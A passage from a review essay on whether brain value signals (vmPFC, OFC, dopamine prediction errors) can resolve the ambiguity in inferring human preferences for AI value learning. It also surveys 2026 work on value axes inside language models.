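Watching people for longer does not solve this problem, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives a number to every action in every situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and confusion. If π stands for everything the person does, a planner and a reward function fit the person when:

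p(R) = π

For any reward function, some planner makes this equation true, because a planner can produce π no matter which reward function it receives. Someone who spends every evening at the piano might love playing, or might hate it and be very bad at avoiding it. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so further observations would add nothing.

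Choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't help here. One very simple explanation is that the person wants nothing and just behaves as they do. Another is that their only goal is to do whatever they do. Both take little longer to describe than the behaviour itself. For any sensible account of a person, there is also another that is about equally complex, in which the person wants the opposite of everything they pursue and has a planner that gets everything backwards.

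These results hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible account is more complex than the odd ones, because it has to specify human biases in detail. For example, the last digits of people's social security numbers can affect how much they will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

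They conclude that a value learner needs "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People constantly make such assumptions about one another, and often agree on them, but can't derive them from observation alone.

A value signal in the chooser's brain seems to supply the missing information. If a scanner could measure R, the observer could compare it with the person's behaviour and learn about p. Someone whose vmPFC signal was higher for fruit than for cake, but who kept eating cake, would then be making a mistake, and a helpful machine could buy them fruit.

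### From suggestion to demonstration

Levy and Glimcher suggested in *The root of all value* that the common scale might become a way to measure preferences from brain activity. But in the experiments they cited, researchers had first estimated preferences from choices and then looked for brain activity that matched.

Mineault and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, want to infer the brain's loss functions, the quantities that its learning processes work to reduce, along with the rewards they work to increase. One route uses the prediction errors that neuroscientists associate with dopamine. In a common model of learning:

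prediction error = reward + γ × value of the next situation − value of the current situation

Here γ is a number up to 1 that discounts the future. If γ is 1, the current situation is worth 5, the next is worth 3 and the prediction error is 2, then the reward was 4. An observer who could track prediction errors and values could therefore calculate rewards without inferring them from behaviour. Mineault and colleagues caution that the real signals are mixed, depend on the body's state and change over time.

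They also propose combining inverse reinforcement learning with brain data, which might reduce both the ambiguity and the need to assume that people are rational. This is still a research programme. They call the combination underexplored and list the difficulty of identifying a unique loss function among the main obstacles.

The vmPFC may not be the best place to look. Mineault and colleagues summarize a proposal by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who traces human motivation to innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem. On this view, the cortex learns what to value over a person's lifetime, partly from rewards that those circuits supply. If so, a vmPFC signal might show what someone wants for lunch but not where their values come from.

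Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, makes a more specific proposal. Developers commonly train language models by having people rate outputs, fitting a second model that predicts the ratings, and adjusting the language model to earn high predicted ratings. Donoso would add a signal from a region such as the vmPFC, ventral striatum or OFC:

score = predicted rating + α × brain signal − β × departure from the original model

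The constant β limits how far training can move the model, and α determines how much the brain signal counts relative to people's ratings. If one answer has a rating of 6 and a signal of 1, and another has a rating of 5 and a signal of 4, then other things being equal, the first wins when α is 0.2 (6.2 against 5.8) and the second wins when α is 0.5 (7 against 6.5). Which answer wins therefore depends on α, which the brain data do not determine.

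Donoso's paper is theoretical and does not test the method. It cites experiments in which EEG signals of reward or error guided robots as they learned, and a 2026 study that used EEG to align a language model's outputs with people's preferences in image generation. These studies show that brain signals can be useful for training, but not that a value signal in the vmPFC would improve a language model.

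The most relevant demonstration is *Using economic value signals from primate prefrontal cortex in neuro-engineering applications* (Rouse, Lupkin and McGinty, 2025). It used OFC recordings from two monkeys that had chosen between pictures worth one to five drops of juice. A program had to predict, from an average of about 28 neurons per session, whether the monkey would take the picture it had viewed first or second. During training, the program received a reward whenever its prediction matched the monkey's choice.

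On new trials the program did better than chance, even after training on noisy copies of only about 126 real trials. It also did better than chance when both pictures were worth the same number of drops, which Rouse and colleagues take as a sign that it detected the monkey's changing sense of value. But the program had learned to predict choices from data that ran until 400 milliseconds after the monkey looked at the second picture, so it might have detected a decision already under way.

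When one picture was worth much more than the other, the monkeys almost always took the better one, but the program's accuracy was far below 100 percent. A program trained on one session could not work on another, because the electrodes recorded different neurons each day. Rouse and colleagues hope such decoders will one day help patients pursue their goals, but so far they have only predicted choices from stored recordings.

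### Cake, fruit and two linking assumptions

If a person picks cake over fruit while a scanner records a higher vmPFC signal for cake, a machine needs a linking assumption to learn anything about the person's goals. A linking assumption is a premise about which feature of brain activity counts as preference. One possible assumption is that the signal encodes what the person wants, and another is that it encodes what the person is about to choose. The table shows three combinations of goal and decision rule that fit the choice, and which item should have the higher signal under each assumption.

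| What the person wants more | Decision rule | Choice | Higher signal if it encodes wanting | Higher signal if it encodes the coming choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | Take what you want more | Cake | Cake | Cake |
| Fruit | Take what you want less | Cake | Fruit | Cake |
| Neither | Take cake out of habit | Cake | Neither | Cake |

If the signal encodes wanting, the scan rules out the second and third rows, and the machine can conclude that the person wants cake. If it encodes the coming choice, the scan would look the same in all three rows, and the machine learns nothing beyond the choice. The second row is plausible, though it looks odd, because people fairly often mean to eat fruit and reach for cake anyway.

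Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, proves a general version of this point. Suppose two models of a person predict the same choices. No amount of brain data can distinguish them unless they predict different signals for those choices, under rules for translating values into signals that the researcher has fixed in advance.

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also extends to brain data. If π includes everything the brain and the person do, then for any goal there is still some planner that would produce all of it. So even a complete record of every neuron would not by itself identify which activity was the goal.

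Experiments can still count against particular linking assumptions. Some neurons in monkeys follow the value of a juice even when the monkey chooses the other one, so those neurons don't simply encode the coming choice. When people had to pick the product they liked least, activity in the vmPFC and ventral striatum followed how well the product fitted the task, which counts against the assumption that the signal encodes wanting. Both results fit a modified assumption that the signal encodes how strongly the person is disposed to choose an item for their current purpose. Under that assumption, all three people in the table would still have a higher signal for cake.

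### Checking the signal against choices

Hayden and Niv imagine neurons whose firing matches value perfectly, as far as anyone can infer value from choices. To show that these neurons encode value and not just preference, an experimenter would need a case in which the two differ and the firing follows value. But the experimenter can measure value only through preference, and so couldn't identify such a case. Hayden and Niv call this "the neuroeconomic relativity problem".

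If someone takes cake while the signal favours fruit, either the person made a mistake or the signal failed to track value. Hayden and Niv think this ambiguity can't be resolved. It already arises in attention training, where choices and the brain signal change together but researchers disagree about whether value has changed.

Automating the calibration leaves the same problem. *NeuRL* (2022) uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer a subject's rewards from behaviour, then learns to predict those rewards from the firing of neurons. It predicted behaviour on individual trials far better than competing methods. But if the inferred rewards reflect a habit rather than a goal, the second step will treat the neural activity that accompanies the habit as reward.

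A signal calibrated on clear choices could still help where choices are missing or mistaken, but it would rarely correct someone who chooses well. Suppose people's careful choices reveal what they prefer, and a decoder calibrated on those choices identifies the preferred option 80 percent of the time. Someone who is rested and well informed might choose wrongly 2 percent of the time. If the decoder's errors are unrelated to the person's, the two will disagree on 21.2 percent of choices, but the person will be wrong and the decoder right on 1.6 percent of all choices. A machine that sided with the decoder would be right in about one disagreement out of thirteen.

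Now suppose the same person is exhausted and chooses wrongly 30 times in 100. The decoder and the person will disagree on 38 of every 100 choices, and the decoder will be right on 24 of those 38. A patient who can't speak or move may be unable to express a choice at all, and then even a mediocre signal is better than nothing. The monkeys in Rouse and colleagues' study were more like the rested person, because on easy trials they were much more reliable than the decoder.

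One limit of this reply is that a decoder that learned from mistaken choices would repeat the mistakes, so its errors would not be independent. Another is that treating careful choices as the standard is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann say a value learner needs. But many people would accept this assumption, and it makes the signal testable. Researchers could let people reconsider their hurried choices and see whether they reverse more of the ones that conflicted with the signal. The signal would have to predict these reversals better than evidence that is easier to collect, such as how long people took to choose or how sure they said they were.

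### A moving scale and unknown amounts

If the signal rescales to the range of values on offer, researchers could include a reference item whose value they know from choices. If a $5 item produces half the maximum response and a new item produces a quarter, the new item is worth $2.50, whatever the range. This works if both items share a range, activity rises linearly with value, and an item worth nothing produces no response. The reference item's value still comes from behaviour, but one well-measured item could help researchers value many others.

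A reference item would not help if Hayden and Niv are right that the signal encodes only relative preference. A machine would learn only which of two options the person preferred, and it could have learned that by offering the choice.

Zhu describes a middle position in which the signal rises with value, but not necessarily in a straight line. A machine could then learn the order of a person's values from brain data, but not the distances between them. Suppose three outcomes produce signals of 1, 2 and 4, and the machine must choose between the middle outcome for certain and an even chance of the best or the worst. If the signals are proportional to value, the gamble is better, because it averages 2.5 and the certain outcome is worth 2. But the true values might be 1, 3 and 4, which have the same order. The certain outcome would then be better, because it would be worth 3 and the gamble would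 still average 2.5.

A machine that makes decisions under uncertainty needs a measure of how much better one option is than another. To get this from the signal, it has to assume that the signal rises in a straight line with value. It could instead infer the differences from choices between gambles, as economists do, but the signal was attractive because it could supply them itself.

### Wanting, liking and considered judgement

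"Preference" can mean what someone is driven to get, what they enjoy once they have it, or what they would endorse after thinking it over. These often agree, but a smoker may crave a cigarette, hardly enjoy it, and wish they had never started. Hayden and Niv note that neuroeconomists' usual definition of value, which they adopt, covers wanting but not liking. Research on mammals suggests that wanting and liking depend on different brain networks and chemical messengers.

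Donoso considers it an advantage that some valuation is automatic, because this gives brain data a degree of objectivity that ratings lack. That may help when raters are careless or want to please. But automatic reactions are the ones people most often want to overrule, so a machine could serve people worse if it gave these reactions more weight than considered ratings.

Zhu uses a model with a long-run self and a short-run self to make this precise:

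utility acted on = λ × long-run utility + (1 − λ) × short-run utility

The long-run self's utility gets a weight λ between 0 and 1, and the short-run self's gets 1 − λ. Suppose a cigarette is worth −4 to the long-run self and +6 to the short-run self. When λ is 0.7, the utility acted on is −1, so the person doesn't smoke. If the sight of a lighter lowers λ to 0.4, the utility rises to +2 and the person smokes. A perfect signal of the utility acted on would then read +2. A machine that treated that signal as the person's preference would fetch cigarettes, and one that tried to maximize it would leave lighters where the person would see them.

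Repeated measurements would help. If the reading is −1 on most days and +2 when a lighter is in view, the machine can detect that the lighter raises the reading. Zhu considers this an advantage of brain data, because people are poor at reporting a craving once it has passed. But the measurements do not show whether the machine should act on the −1 or the +2.

### Comparing one person with another

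A machine that serves a household or a country has to weigh one person's wants against another's. Even if each brain valued everything on one perfect scale, that would not provide a scale for comparing values between people. Donoso acknowledges that brain data differ between people and that researchers must align them before combining them, but the choice of alignment method can determine what each person receives.

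Suppose Ana's signal ranges from 0 to 4 and Ben's from 0 to 2. The last slice of cake produces a signal of 2 in Ana and 1.5 in Ben. If the machine compares the raw signals, it gives the cake to Ana. If it first divides each signal by that person's maximum, Ana's becomes 0.5 and Ben's 0.75, so it gives the cake to Ben. The first method might favor Ana because her blood vessels produce a strong BOLD signal. The second relies on a principle of fairness, rather than a fact about brains, when it assumes that everyone's strongest desire matters equally.

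Brain signals are no worse than bids for comparing how much different people want something. A rich person may bid more for cake than a poor person who wants it more, and economists have never found a purely factual way to correct for this. Many uses don't require comparing people. An assistant that works for one patient only has to compare how much that patient wants different things. But if it relied on electrodes like those in Rouse and colleagues' study, it might have to recalibrate whenever the electrodes recorded from different neurons.

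### Options that nobody can see in a scanner

The machine's most important decisions may involve things that nobody has experienced, such as a new institution or a life spent in another country. People in a scanner can read a description or imagine the result, but their response may depend on the wording or on which details come to mind. The vmPFC signal recorded while someone reads about a new pension system may therefore not reflect how much they would value living under it.

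Training a language model raises a more practical version of the problem, because it requires scores for far more outputs than people could read in a brain scanner. Donoso therefore suggests using a model that predicts the brain signal for outputs nobody has seen. The machine would then be using a prediction of a signal that researchers had calibrated on choices, not a direct measure of preference.

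Prediction errors also matter more when a machine searches for the output with the highest predicted score. If the errors and the true signals are independent, vary equally and both follow bell curves, then on average half of the highest-scoring output's lead over a typical output is error.

Ratings have the same weakness, since developers already train one model to predict what people would say about outputs they have never read. It matters more whether brain data add anything. Donoso assumes they are useful only when they are cheaper to collect than behaviour or reveal information that behaviour can't. Brain scans are rarely cheaper, but they might reveal hidden information. Donoso suggests using brain signals of confidence to give uncertain ratings less weight. That seems more promising than treating vmPFC activity itself as a reward, although developers could also ask people how sure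 they are.

### The economists' version of the argument

Economists have debated for years whether brain data can correct the preferences inferred from people's choices. Hayden and Niv cite Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's 2008 essay "The Case for Mindless Economics" as an example of the view that economists need not ask whether utility exists in the brain. If utility is just a summary of someone's choices, a brain signal that conflicts with those choices can't show that the utility is wrong. Zhu cites the same essay to support a warning that brain images can make disputed judgements about welfare look like scientific facts.

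A value learner can't simply adopt this view, because if it treats every choice as correct, it will help the smoker to smoke and the exhausted shopper to buy the wrong ticket. To treat some choices as mistakes, it needs a standard for deciding which ones. Gul and Pesendorfer's objection therefore applies to anyone who expects brain data to supply that standard, but it doesn't make the data irrelevant to a machine meant to correct mistakes.

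Zhu sets four conditions for using brain data in judgements about welfare. The signal must measure what researchers say it measures, and the data must distinguish between rival models of the decision. Researchers must state and defend their standard of welfare, and any policy must suit the institutions that would carry it out, including their rules on fairness and privacy.

Smoking is Zhu's main example. On one theory, smokers weigh the pleasure against the harm and consistently follow a plan that suits them. On another, cues such as the sight of a cigarette push them into choices against their long-term interests. Zhu argues that both theories can predict the same uptake of smoking, response to an expected price rise and stated wish to quit. But the theories imply different prediction errors in the brain, so brain data could in principle distinguish them. Existing studies of adolescents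 can't, because they don't test both theories in the same setting with an agreed link between values and signals.

Even a decisive result would not determine what the government should do. Britain's Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026 restricts tobacco sales by date of birth. The official assessment behind it was based on the policy's effects on health and used no brain measurements. Brain data might have strengthened the claim that young smokers choose under the influence of cues, but could not have shown that health is the right standard.

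Zhu proves this last point within the model. The standard of welfare affects neither people's choices nor their brain activity, so any given choices and scans are equally likely whichever standard is correct. With the numbers from the cigarette example, removing lighters from view is good by the long-run standard and bad by the short-run one, and no experiment on the smoker can show which standard is correct. Zhu's framework is conceptual, and nobody has yet used it to audit a body of published studies.

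Zhu extends the argument to machines trained on human feedback. Such a machine may contain a signal that predicts its score, but this signal is a quantity in a computation and doesn't measure what is good for the user.

### The search for a value axis in language models

In 2026 several groups looked for a common scale of value inside language models. Studying models avoids many of the practical problems of brain research, because researchers can record all of a model's internal activity without noise and alter it at will. Williams (2026) reviews this work in *Do bots feel bad?* and asks whether it shows that models have anything like pleasure and displeasure.

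Ren and colleagues gave models transcripts of pairs of conversations, presented as the models' own, and asked which had made them "more happy / less sad". They used the answers to assign each conversation a utility. The answers were fairly consistent, especially in larger models, and choices between bundles suggested that the utilities had magnitudes and not just ranks. In twelve models, they also trained probes, which are simple statistical models, to estimate utilities from internal activity. The probes' estimates predicted 82.9 percent of preferences, compared with 84.6 percent for utilities fitted directly to the answers.

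The method is structured like a typical brain-imaging study. Williams sees the probes as some evidence that the models represent value, but points out that Ren and colleagues did not alter the activity to see whether the models' choices changed.

Han and colleagues trained a small model to find its way through a maze in which some tiles brought a reward and others a penalty. The model's activity after reward tiles lay in nearly the opposite direction to its activity after penalty tiles. The researchers interpret the two directions as ends of one axis, which they compare to Levy and Glimcher's common currency. When they pushed the activity towards the penalty end, the model expressed doubt about its answers, refused more requests and repeatedly interrupted its own reasoning.

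Williams replies that a common currency has to help the model compare options now or change what it does later, not just affect its behaviour. Han and colleagues did not find separate values for different options or show that the model used the signal to learn. The axis might instead represent how well the current attempt is going.

According to Williams, the best evidence so far of a value scale that drives choices comes from Gilg and colleagues. They had models choose between tasks and found a direction in the internal activity that matched the preferences. Changing the activity along this direction could make a model choose a task it would otherwise have turned down, though the effect appeared in Gemma-3-27B and not in a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B. Removing the direction left the model's ordinary choices almost unchanged, so it is at most part of the mechanism. Similarly, stimulating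 the OFC shifts monkeys' choices, while silencing it in rats can leave familiar choices intact.

Williams argues that even a complete common currency would be only weak evidence of pleasure or displeasure. A calm chess player can follow the value of a position without feeling any better or worse. Sofroniew and colleagues studied emotion directly and found an axis in a Claude model that correlated with human ratings of how pleasant different emotions are (r = 0.81). But the model used the same representations for its own replies and for the user's messages, so they might reflect the emotions of whichever character is speaking.

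Linking assumptions matter here too. Ren and colleagues let models end conversations early and found that they tended to leave the ones the analysis had assigned low utility, although this varied between models. The models may have left to escape something unpleasant. Williams suggests that they may instead have learned which topics are inappropriate, and that this led them both to end those conversations and to describe them as sad. Researchers could investigate by keeping the conversation the same, changing the activity the probe identified, and seeing whether the model leaves.
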